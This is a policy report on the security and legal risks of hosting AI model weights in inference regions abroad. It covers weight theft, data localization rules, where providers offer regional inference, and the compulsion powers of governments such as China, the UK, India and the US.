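# Legal compulsion and physical access when AI model weights are hosted in additional countries

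## What a new inference region is and what it exposes

An inference region is a data centre, or a group of them in one country, from which a company serves an AI model. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A model cannot run without its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so a company that opens a region in another country also puts a copy of the weights there. A second government could then legally demand that copy, and people who work in the building could gain physical access to it. How much this matters depends on what is stored on the machines and who has power over them.

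### Why the weights have to be there

Weights are worth stealing because they cost a great deal to produce and very little to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed about thirty security and AI experts on protecting weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. A thief who has the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

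Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't control how that copy is used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, people who hold the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy once it has spread.

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to work through the weights again. RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their day, at terabytes. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second would take 80 seconds to send one terabyte, while users expect many tokens every second, so the machines cannot fetch the weights from abroad for each token and must hold them in memory. Some models use only part of their weights for any one token, but the part changes from token to token, so the full set still has to be nearby. A busy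 region runs many sets at once and keeps files on disk from which to reload them, so the host country usually holds many copies of the weights.

RAND considers the size of frontier models a help to defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. That is reasonable for theft over a network, but size helps less against someone with physical access to the machine, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive.

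Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) gives many of the commercial reasons companies accept this exposure. Machines near the users answer faster and use less long-distance bandwidth. In parts of the United States a grid connection can take years, and some counties have stopped approving data centres, while other governments offer energy, quick permits and subsidies. Gulf states also bring capital. Some customers want their data processed in their own country, sometimes because a data localization rule (a law that keeps certain data inside a country) requires it. Only some of these reasons tie a region to a particular country. A company can look for power in many places, but it has far fewer to choose from if it wants to answer users in Jakarta quickly.

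### Who has a hand on the machine

Four parties matter at any region. The developer trained the model and wants to keep the weights secret. The operator runs the machines, so its staff hold the administrative passwords and replace broken parts. The building's owner controls the doors, power and cooling, and may never log in to any machine. The host government makes the law that binds everyone on the site and can use police to enforce it.

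One company can fill several of these roles. Google trains models and runs its own data centres, so at some sites it is the developer, operator and owner. A developer that rents capacity from a cloud company, which leases a hall from a property firm, has two other businesses between itself and its weights.

More than one government may claim authority over a new inference region. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds for such claims that international law recognises. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

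A territorial claim and a nationality claim can apply to the same machine. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a data centre in Bahrain. Bahrain has a territorial claim because the servers are on its territory, and the United States has a nationality claim because an American company controls them. Bahraini officials can send someone to the building, and American officials can serve an order on the company's headquarters. If a French developer ran its own machines in Virginia, the United States would have the territorial claim and France the nationality claim.

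Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a government that claims jurisdiction can actually compel access depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. Still, an American developer that hosts its weights abroad with an American operator remains under American jurisdiction and also comes under the host country's.

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how common this arrangement is. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, one standard question about each of 193 countries, ran further searches where it found nothing clear, and checked everything they recorded by hand. They found 775 existing or planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the investment value.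 Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects, with 5% of the value, and companies from the host country operated 10%, with 11% of the value.

The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which hold 36% of the value. American companies operate about three quarters of the rest, or 48% of the value of all the projects. The researchers combine that share with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and estimate that American jurisdiction could reach roughly 76% of the total through either the operator or the location.

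These numbers are rough, as the researchers acknowledge. The estimates use money as a stand-in for computing power, many of the projects were still only planned, and there is little public information on Chinese data centres. The standard question was also about "sovereign compute projects", so the sample probably favours national prestige schemes over ordinary commercial regions.

This dataset defines "operator" broadly, as any company that either ran the data centre or provided the cloud service. The default list includes Equinix, which is better known for renting out space and power than for running its customers' machines. Power over the company renting out the space gives a government much less access to weights than power over the people who have the passwords. The dataset is good evidence that data centres are often in one country and their operators from another, but it provides little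 evidence about who could reach a particular model's weights.

### Three different losses

Arguments about hosting abroad tend to run together losses that have little in common.

A new inference region puts users' data at risk because the requests people send and the answers they get pass through its machines. The United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Someone who obtains a customer's records this way learns what the customer asked but can't run the model. Running it requires the weights, and a thief who copies those gets no log of who used the model or for what.

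Loss of service is a separate risk from theft of weights, because a provider can move traffic elsewhere and rebuild but can't undo the copying of its weights. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then added water damage. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Such attacks are a serious risk of operating in the region, but Brookings reports no theft of weights in this one.

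This report focuses on the loss of weights. It covers the other two only where they are relevant to that loss, for instance when a law written for customer records might also apply to a model.

### How hard the weights are to steal

People in the field most often use the scale from RAND's study. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. RAND suggests measures for each level, and the last column below lists some that concern the data centre.

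| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures at the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's site |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Guards, entry by authorisation only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorised devices |
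| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices |

RAND's security levels address insider threats only from SL3 up, so meeting SL2 does not ensure that a region is protected against its own technicians. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it. RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still ranks protecting weights from top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

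RAND points out that otherwise comprehensive security fails if a less protected copy of the weights exists somewhere. A company that has reached SL3 at home and opens a region abroad at SL2 is therefore only at SL2 against theft.

The second, more fundamental difficulty is that most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government trying to take the weights in secret. RAND says companies will find it much harder to protect the weights where intelligence services have a history of using state power to run operations on their own soil. A host government may be able to act openly, by sending an inspector or a judge's order, and RAND did not design its security levels around that.

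### What is on the public record

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. None seems to have become public between then and early December 2026.

RAND reports that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. This is compatible with the previous statement, since weights can leak without anyone breaking in to steal them.

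The absence of known cases is some evidence against frequent, clumsy theft, but almost none against rare, careful theft by a state. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intruders of that class often go undetected for years. A government that copied a model would also have good reason to keep it secret.

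News reports about Chinese companies "stealing" American models are mostly about distillation, not theft of the weights. In September 2026 NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in an advisory on distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains that someone queries a model millions of times and uses the answers to build a dataset that reproduces its behaviour. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model, because it counts mimicry as well as copying. But the imitator needs only access to the service and never holds the original weights, so the location of the servers is almost irrelevant.

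### The question a new country raises

A developer considering a new region already bears some risk because it serves the model somewhere, and a model offered to the public is already fairly exposed. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that a model used only internally is probably no easier to steal than one offered to the public, and possibly harder.

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get at model weights, and many of them work much the same way in Ohio as in Bahrain. For example, an attacker could find a forgotten copy with weaker protection, bribe a technician, exploit a supplier with too much access, or get past the guards. Each new data center, in any country, gives attackers another chance to succeed.

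The host government might have a different kind of power over the site, because its officials may be able to enter openly or order the operator to help, while a foreign spy would have to sneak in. But the developer's home government already has similar powers over the sites it hosts, and a capable intelligence service can attack existing regions remotely, without hosting any. So it isn't obvious that adding a host country changes much.

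Hosting weights in a new country may create a new way of losing them, or it may only add another place where the existing ways can work. If the country itself adds a danger, the first region there adds more risk than a second. Otherwise, the added risk depends almost entirely on how many sites there are and how well they are protected.

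## Deciding whether the weights need to be in the country

Requests for a new region often start with a rule about user data, as when a bank or a ministry says its data has to stay in the country. These rules usually don't mention weights, but the weights have to be on the machine that processes the user's text. If the text can't leave the country, the weights have to be there too.

That reasoning holds only when the rule restricts where a company processes data. If it restricts only storage, the company can keep its records in the country and send each request abroad for the few seconds it takes to answer.

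### Three kinds of localization rule

*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) lists Russia's Law 242-FZ, China's Data Security Law and the transfer restrictions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as data localization requirements. That grouping works for an argument about sovereignty, but deciding where to put weights requires separating three kinds of rule: storage rules, which require the data, or a copy of it, to be kept in the country; processing rules, which allow work on the data only in the country; and supplier rules, which allow purchases only from companies under local control. Governments often amend these rules. The duties below are as they stood in the years given, and a company would need to check the text now in force before relying on any of them.

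India lets payment companies process payments abroad, although the wording of its rule suggests otherwise. The Reserve Bank of India's 2018 directive requires these companies to keep payment data "stored in a system only in India", but the bank's 2019 guidance allows foreign processing if they delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. If the same reasoning applies to an AI model that handles payment data, the model can run abroad, for example in Singapore.

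India's general privacy law of 2023 is looser still, because it lets personal data leave the country unless the government restricts the destination. But the 2025 rules under that law let the government stop the largest data holders from sending specified data out of India. If the government specified chatbot conversations, those companies would need local inference.

Vietnam's 2022 cybersecurity decree is an example of a storage rule. It required Vietnamese companies to keep certain user data in the country, but foreign companies in listed sectors had to do so only if the Ministry of Public Security ordered it after a violation. It didn't forbid companies from processing a copy elsewhere. A new Vietnamese cybersecurity law took effect in July 2026, so the decree may not reflect current requirements.

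China's 2021 personal information law is written as a storage rule, but it can have the effect of requiring local processing too. Operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle personal information above an official volume threshold, must store it in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. If a chatbot with millions of users ran outside China, almost every conversation would be an export. A developer that couldn't get approval for those exports would have to run the model in China.

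Saudi Arabia's 2020 cloud security controls came closer to an outright rule that processing must happen in the country. Providers serving government bodies and critical infrastructure had to run the service from inside the kingdom, including storage, processing and disaster recovery. Saudi authorities have since revised the controls, and the country's privacy law, which covers far more companies, allows transfers abroad under certain conditions.

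The GDPR doesn't really fit any of the three. It says a transfer out of the EU "shall take place only if" the company meets certain conditions, such as approved contract terms or a finding by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately. A developer can therefore serve Europeans from abroad if it meets these conditions. If it prefers to avoid them, one site in any member state is enough, so it can choose among 27 host governments.

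Supplier rules restrict who can run the service. France, for example, steers sensitive state data towards cloud companies with a security certification that caps non-European ownership. An approved supplier can run a model only if it has the weights, so a rule like this can mean sharing them with another company as well as hosting them in another country. A developer that won't accept that loses those customers, however many regions it opens.

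Only a processing rule clearly forces local inference. A storage rule does so if the government controls exports tightly enough, and a supplier rule does so if the developer wants that business. Customers also ask for local processing when no law requires it, because it is easier to explain to an auditor. That is a legitimate commercial reason, but whoever approves the region should know whether the law requires local processing or customers prefer it.

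### What the providers sell

The market already separates storage from inference. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* defines data residency as control over where the company stores customer content, and inference residency as a promise that the GPUs processing that content are in the chosen region. According to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025), OpenAI introduced European storage in February 2025, added nine more storage locations that October, and began offering local inference in the United States and Europe only in January 2026.

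OpenAI now offers local storage in ten places. It also offers local inference in three of them, which are the United States, Europe (the European Economic Area plus Switzerland) and the United Arab Emirates. The other seven are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. This is good evidence that many customers can accept a promise of local storage alone, although the list wouldn't show those who can't.

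Even inference residency may not satisfy a strict rule on where data is processed. OpenAI's promise covers only work done on GPUs, so ordinary processors in other countries may still route requests or extract text from uploaded files. A developer could bring its weights into a country to comply with a law and still break it if the surrounding software sends the same data abroad.

A second complication is that a cloud provider may process a request elsewhere even when the customer sends it to a local address. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three options on Bedrock, AWS's service for using Claude and other models. A request can stay in one AWS Region, move among Regions in a geography such as the EU, or go to any supported commercial Region worldwide. Microsoft offers a similar choice on Azure and keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography under every option.

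InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude on Azure has a Swedish endpoint, but that its deployment type allows inference anywhere. This has been a problem for European customers. Google Cloud also warns that its global endpoints may process a request in any of its locations.

Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two inference settings for the company's own service, "us" and "global", so a European customer who wants processing in Europe has to go through a cloud company.

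### Where the newest models run

AWS publishes the options for each Claude model, and they differ widely. The table below shows where customers could confine a request to one Region or geography at the start of November 2026, shortly before Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

| Model | Places with a confined option on AWS |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | United States, Canada |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | United States, Canada, EU, Australia |
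| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States, Canada, EU, United Kingdom, Australia, Japan |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States, Canada, EU, Australia, India, South Korea |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | United States, Canada, EU, United Kingdom, Australia, India, South Korea, Singapore |

Fable 5.1, which AWS calls Anthropic's frontier model, has the shortest list of places. Customers in 27 Regions outside the United States and Canada can call it only through global routing, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* shows that even a confined request from Canada may run either there or in the United States. Sonnet 5.5 also has fewer places than Sonnet 5, but Opus 5.5 adds Japan and the United Kingdom to Opus 5's list and drops India and South Korea. Fable 5 was already on sale in June, yet in November it still had the same short list as Fable 5.1. A model's capability, or the number of chips it needs, seems to matter at least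 as much as how new it is.

Amazon is both the developer and the operator of its Nova models. Nova Lite can run entirely within the AWS Regions in the UAE and Jakarta, but the next generation, Nova 2 Lite, is available from both places only through global routing.

Regional options for OpenAI's models also lag behind the models' release. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that the UAE option started with only GPT-5.2, when the GPT-5.6 family was already out. OpenAI has since added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna there, but offers GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra with residency only in the United States and the EU. Microsoft announced GPT-5.6 alongside a new Asia-Pacific zone, but says GPT-6 Astra launched on Azure with global processing and an American zone.

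The newest models are not limited to the United States and seem to reach Europe quickly. *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)*, a listing by the reseller EUrouter, already includes GPT-6.2 Astra with processing confined to the EU.

Google's pattern is similar. Hamamoto (2026), in *Vertex AI in the Tokyo Region*, checked Google's tables in September and found that none of its seven Asia-Pacific regions offered Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tokyo offered seven of 37 Google models. Google promised to process data in Japan for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of 128,000 tokens, but not with one of a million. Hamamoto thinks Google runs new models from fewer places because chips are scarce. That seems more likely to me than a security policy, and the providers' documentation doesn't give security as the reason.

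All of this evidence shows what companies promise customers, which only partly establishes where the weights are. If AWS offers to process a request entirely in Mumbai, the weights must be there. They may also be in Jakarta even if AWS makes no such offer there, because AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* includes every commercial Region among the possible destinations for global routing. Lists of where a model is "available" are even weaker evidence. AWS launched Fable 5 in Virginia and Stockholm, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* found it active in Ireland and Tokyo in July, yet the November table has no option that keeps a Fable 5 request in Europe or Japan.

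AWS also notes that the destinations for global routing can change as it adds Regions, while those for a named geography stay fixed. A developer that decides against hosting weights in a country therefore has to make sure its cloud partner can't add that country to the global pool later. Otherwise the weights could end up there even if no one asked for a local region.

### Cheaper answers than a local copy

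There are four alternatives to putting the best model in the country, and it makes sense to try them in order, starting with the one that gives up the least.

A developer can serve the country from outside, and the added delay is smaller than people tend to assume. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 9 milliseconds between Jakarta and Singapore, and at least 130 between Jakarta and the American west coast. Real cables take longer routes, which might double the delay. But a user waits for the round trip roughly once per answer, because the tokens stream back one after another, and an answer may take ten seconds to write. The delay matters more for live speech, and for agents that make many calls in a row, since 200 calls at 130 milliseconds each add 26 seconds.

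A company serving a model from outside the country can meet GDPR-style conditions with some legal work, but it can't meet rules that require local storage or processing. The revenue at stake is only that from customers who would refuse to buy without local processing, which is usually much less than the country's total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all charge about 10% more to confine recent models to a region. That premium adds about $10 million on $100 million of sales, so the case for hosting in a region probably has to rest on the customers the company would otherwise lose.

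Some customers want a local copy because they fear a foreign government will cut off their access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the order on 30 June. A local copy wouldn't have preserved access if the order was obeyed, because the order covered foreign nationals wherever they were.

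If the law requires only that data be stored in the country, the developer can store it there and run the model elsewhere. *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS post republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, describes how Indian customers can use Claude this way. Their requests start in Mumbai or Hyderabad and another Region does the computation, while logs and other saved data stay in the customer's Region. The delay is the same as when serving from outside the country, and the developer also pays for local storage. The host government can reach the stored conversations, but the weights are not in the country for it to take.

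The compliance risk comes from temporary copies. OpenAI may keep data derived from a prompt on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and for storage-only regions those machines can be abroad. A rule with a short deadline for deleting foreign copies, such as India's rule for payment data, could cover this derived data.

If a rule really does require processing in the country, the developer can host a weaker model there. Brookings argues that governments should ask which workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and a company can ask the same about its own models. If the surrounding software is also local, this option removes most of the delay and meets the rule. The developer loses revenue, because some customers will want the best model, and it has to maintain an older model for local use. The resulting offer can also be weak. Google Cloud's endpoints in the Middle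 East, for example, support older models and don't guarantee where processing happens.

An older model is still worth stealing, but its value falls as better models come out. A sensible policy would be to host a model in a riskier country only after an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) of about the same ability is available. The developer could also host an open-weight model there from the start, which leaves nothing secret to steal, but any competitor can host the same model, so there is little profit in it.

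The last alternative is to stay out of the market, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in mainland China. This avoids compliance costs, but the company gives up all the revenue and local competitors get the customers. For most countries it would be an overreaction to a storage rule, but it is better than opening a region whose risk the company has judged too high.

### The VPN companies that left India

Companies have removed servers from a country because of a data rule. In April 2022 India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record their customers' names, addresses and assigned internet addresses and keep the records for at least five years. A VPN hides its user's location and traffic, and the order would have made many providers break their main promise, which is to keep no logs.

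ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their physical servers from India that summer, and Proton VPN followed in September. Several kept selling Indian connections through "virtual" locations, which give the user an Indian internet address from a machine in another country. ExpressVPN's machines were in Singapore and the United Kingdom. Customers kept the service with a slower connection, and Indian officials no longer had a server to seize or local staff to question.

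Leaving didn't clearly end the legal duty. CERT-In said its order applied to anyone serving users in India, with or without a presence there. The government also kept some power over distribution. Around the start of 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after officials demanded it. A developer that serves a country from abroad should expect similar pressure on its apps, payments or local sales office. This pressure doesn't give the government the weights, but it can take away the revenue the developer hoped to keep by serving from abroad.

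The VPN companies could also leave India more easily than an AI developer could. Their servers were cheap and held little worth copying, so the companies could operate there until the rule changed and then leave. A developer can also wipe its machines when it leaves, but it can't erase a copy that someone has already taken, so it has to decide whether to host the weights in a country before sending them there.

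## Working out what the host government can demand

Once a developer has decided that its weights need to be in a country, it has to find out what officials there could lawfully make it or its operator do. A government normally has several legal powers over the same building. People tend to look first at the best-known statute, such as China's National Intelligence Law or the American CLOUD Act, but a different power may be the one that covers the weights.

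### Five kinds of demand

A production order requires a company to hand over something it already has, such as a customer's emails or a log file. Police and courts use these orders every day. If an order can cover model weights, complying takes little more than copying files.

A technical assistance order requires a company to help officials gain access, for example by removing encryption, installing the officials' software or changing how a product works. If a developer encrypts its weights so that the operator can't read them, a production order to the operator yields only scrambled files. But an assistance order might require someone to change the system to make the files readable.

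A general duty to help the intelligence services is vaguer, because it doesn't specify which records to hand over or what tasks to perform. The usual example is Article 7 of the National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work. Article 14 lets the agencies require whatever help is "necessary".

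Search and seizure doesn't depend on the company's cooperation, since officials can enter the building and take the machine. Nearly every country allows this in criminal cases. The power covers physical objects, so it applies whether or not weights legally count as a "communication". Officials can't read encrypted drives without the key, but they often have the power to demand it. In Britain, refusing to hand over a key demanded under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 can mean two years in prison, or five in a national security case.

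In an emergency requisition the state takes temporary control of private property, usually during a war or disaster and in return for payment. Article 17 of the Chinese law goes further and lets intelligence officers requisition communications equipment and buildings whenever their work requires it. They have to return the property and pay for losses, but someone could copy the model weights from a server before it is returned and keep the copy. In the United States the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew from time to time, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate its facilities. The Act's power to requisition property outright lapsed in 1953.

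### Six questions for each power

The same six questions work for any of these powers in any country.

1. Who can officials order? Check the developer, the operator and the building's owner separately, because a law may cover one and miss the others.
2. Do weights fall within what officials can demand? This depends on how the law defines "data" or "information", and on the purposes for which officials may use the power.
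3. Who authorises the order? An independent judge is the best answer, and the agency that wants the weights is the worst.
4. Is the order secret? If the operator can't tell the developer, the developer can't contest the order and may never learn that a copy exists.
5. Can the company challenge the order before complying? A right to sue afterwards is worth little once officials have a copy.
6. What is the penalty for refusing? A large company can absorb a fine, while its local manager probably won't accept a prison term.

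The fifth question deserves the most attention. Ordinary privacy advice tends to underrate it, because a person can still win damages years after the police unlawfully read their emails.

The law on what a host government can demand is often scattered. A statute's definitions, usually at the back, list who can be ordered to do what, while the rules on approval and secrecy may be in separate regulations. For instance, Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act leaves the approval procedure to rules issued in 2009.

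### The answers for six countries

The table applies the questions to one or two laws in each country. The British, Australian, Indian and Emirati rows describe those laws as they stood at the end of 2024, so anyone relying on them should check for later amendments.

| Law | Who can be ordered | Are weights covered? | Who authorises | Secret? | Challenge before complying? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
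| China: National Intelligence Law (2017, amended 2018) | Any organisation or citizen | Probably; officers may examine and take files and articles | The intelligence agencies | Yes | Complaints only; no procedure to suspend a demand | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution |
| UK: Investigatory Powers Act (2016, amended 2024) | Telecoms operators, very broadly defined | Probably, under an equipment interference warrant | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Yes | For capability notices, a review that suspends most duties | Court injunction |
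| Australia: Assistance and Access Act (2018) | Almost any company behind an online service | Only if a separate warrant reaches them | Agency heads, or the Attorney-General for new capabilities | Yes | Expert assessment of new capabilities; judicial review | About A$10 million at 2018 rates |
| India: IT Act, section 69 | Anyone in charge of a computer | Yes, on the wording | A senior home ministry official | Yes | No special procedure; a petition to a High Court | Up to seven years in prison |
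| UAE: criminal procedure law (2022) | Anyone holding the item | Yes, if an investigation needs them | A public prosecutor | Yes | No clear procedure | Criminal penalties |
| US: CLOUD Act (2018) | Communications and cloud providers | If they are a customer's files | A judge, for stored content | If a court orders it | Yes, a motion to quash | Contempt of court |
| US: FISA section 702 (2008, widened 2024) | The same providers, plus firms with access to their equipment | Perhaps, for a foreign developer | Officials, under procedures a court approves yearly | Yes | Yes, in a secret court | Contempt of court |

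Under the British Act, a technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help officials, who then need a warrant each time they use it. An equipment interference warrant lets an agency access a device to obtain communications, data about the equipment or "any other information", and a telecoms operator can be required to help. The definition of an operator includes services that help people create, manage or store communications, so it probably covers a cloud company and may well cover a chatbot.

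Australia's Assistance and Access Act lets officials require a company to give help it can already provide or to build a new capability. A notice under the Act can't require the company to build a "systemic weakness" into encryption, and it doesn't replace a warrant.

India's law is much wider. Section 69 covers any information "generated, transmitted, received or stored in any computer resource", and the Act's definition of information expressly includes software, computer programs and databases. Model weights fit that wording very well. No judge takes part, but a committee of senior officials reviews the orders afterwards.

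The UAE row shows only the prosecutor's ordinary power. The state security service works under a separate 2003 law whose official text is hard to find, so a developer can't answer the six questions for the power it would worry about most. Unanswered questions about secrecy or appeal should count against a country.

### American law and the statute that expired

The CLOUD Act requires an American provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad (quoted in Hamamoto, 2026, *Which Government Can Reach Your Data Abroad?*). Whether providers had to produce data stored abroad was disputed before the Act. Investigators still need ordinary criminal process, which for stored content normally means a warrant from a judge.

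Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies compel providers to help them target non-Americans who appear to be outside the country. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures once a year, but officials choose the individual targets without court approval. The government estimates that there were about 350,000 targets in 2025.

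In 2024 Congress widened the list of companies that must help with surveillance under Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the list now includes any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Congress exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities, and hotels and similar places, but not data centres. If a French developer rents a hall in Virginia, Section 702 could therefore cover its landlord as well as its cloud company.

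Section 702 then expired on 12 June 2026, but the collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until their own expiry dates. A provider can still challenge a directive before the surveillance court, and the court can still hold the provider in contempt for disobeying an order to comply. After a predecessor law expired in 2008, the same court ruled that it could enforce directives issued under that law.

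The current authorisation seems to run until 17 March 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to renew the power through the annual defence bill, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported opposition from senators who want a warrant requirement first. As of 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still listed renewal as undecided. The proposed warrant would protect only Americans, so it wouldn't help a foreign developer. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target after March. An expiry date in a surveillance law should carry little weight when a developer chooses a region that will run for ten years.

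### Whether weights fall inside these laws

None of the laws in the table mentions model weights. Legislatures wrote most of them to get at messages, customer records and evidence of crime, and a developer's lawyer would argue that a trade secret is none of these.

That argument works in some settings. The CLOUD Act's duty covers the contents of communications and records "pertaining to a customer or subscriber". If Google runs Gemini on its own machines, the weights belong to Google and don't pertain to any particular customer, so the duty doesn't cover them. Investigators would need an ordinary search warrant or subpoena and would have to connect the weights to a crime.

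The argument is much weaker when the developer rents its machines, because the weights are then files uploaded by a cloud company's customer, legally much like somebody's photographs. A communications law that doesn't cover the weights in a data center the developer runs can therefore cover them on rented machines. Courts haven't ruled on this for weights, but it follows from how these laws treat stored files in general.

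Section 702 is still poorly suited to obtaining weights. The agencies pick targets by email address or phone number and collect what those people send, receive or store. An American company's own weights shouldn't qualify for collection. But officials could target a foreign developer's engineer if they thought the engineer's account held foreign intelligence, and that account might lead to the weights.

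Officials also need a permitted purpose. British intelligence agencies can get an equipment interference warrant for national security, serious crime, or the country's economic well-being, but only where that economic interest bears on national security. They might get one to find out whether a foreign model can design weapons, or to look for flaws in a system that a hostile army uses, but not to copy a model to help a British competitor. Kurosaki notes that by January 2026 more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 initiatives to build AI that doesn't depend on foreigners. Governments that want to avoid this dependence will find it easier to describe a rival's weights as a security matter.

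The Chinese law barely limits the purposes for which agencies can use it. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points out that the law never defines "intelligence" and that the interests it protects include economic prosperity and sustainable development. It protects trade secrets only by forbidding officers to leak them, so an agency could take the weights without breaking the law as long as it kept them to itself.

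American constitutional law has a similar gap. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected that a regulator would use its data and disclose it to others. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay when it takes them, but it didn't give the company a right to keep the data from the government.

Laws on AI may turn out to be the best legal basis for a demand. The EU's AI Act is not an intelligence-access law, as Hamamoto says, but Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, either through its ordinary interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Refusal can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to explain their training data and algorithms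 to inspectors and to give technical support. Queries to the running model will usually satisfy an inspector. But these laws were at least written for AI models, and the European one applies to any model sold in the EU, even if the servers are elsewhere.

Some European rules instead protect data against orders from foreign governments. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable only through an international agreement such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Weights aren't usually personal data, but the EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud companies to guard against foreign government access to non-personal data they hold in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. Neither rule restrains the host government's own police and intelligence services.

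The doubt about trade secrets is a decent defence against orders written for communications, but a poor one against a search, a British equipment warrant or section 69. There seems to be no public case of a government ordering a company to hand over the weights of a commercial model, so this analysis is an interpretation of legal texts that no court has tested on this question.

### The British order to Apple

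The closest thing to a test case is Britain's attempt to keep its access to encrypted iCloud accounts. Apple encrypts all iCloud data, but by default it keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can decrypt the data if it receives a warrant. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, keeps the keys for most data on the user's devices instead, so Apple can't read a backup even if a court orders it to.

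In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice requiring access to such accounts, including those of users outside Britain. Apple withdrew the setting from British users the same month. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) says this appears to have been how Apple complied, although outsiders can't check that against the notice. Users outside Britain can still use the setting, but new users in Britain still can't turn it on. Apple has told existing British users that they will have to turn it off, though it had set no deadline by late November 2026.

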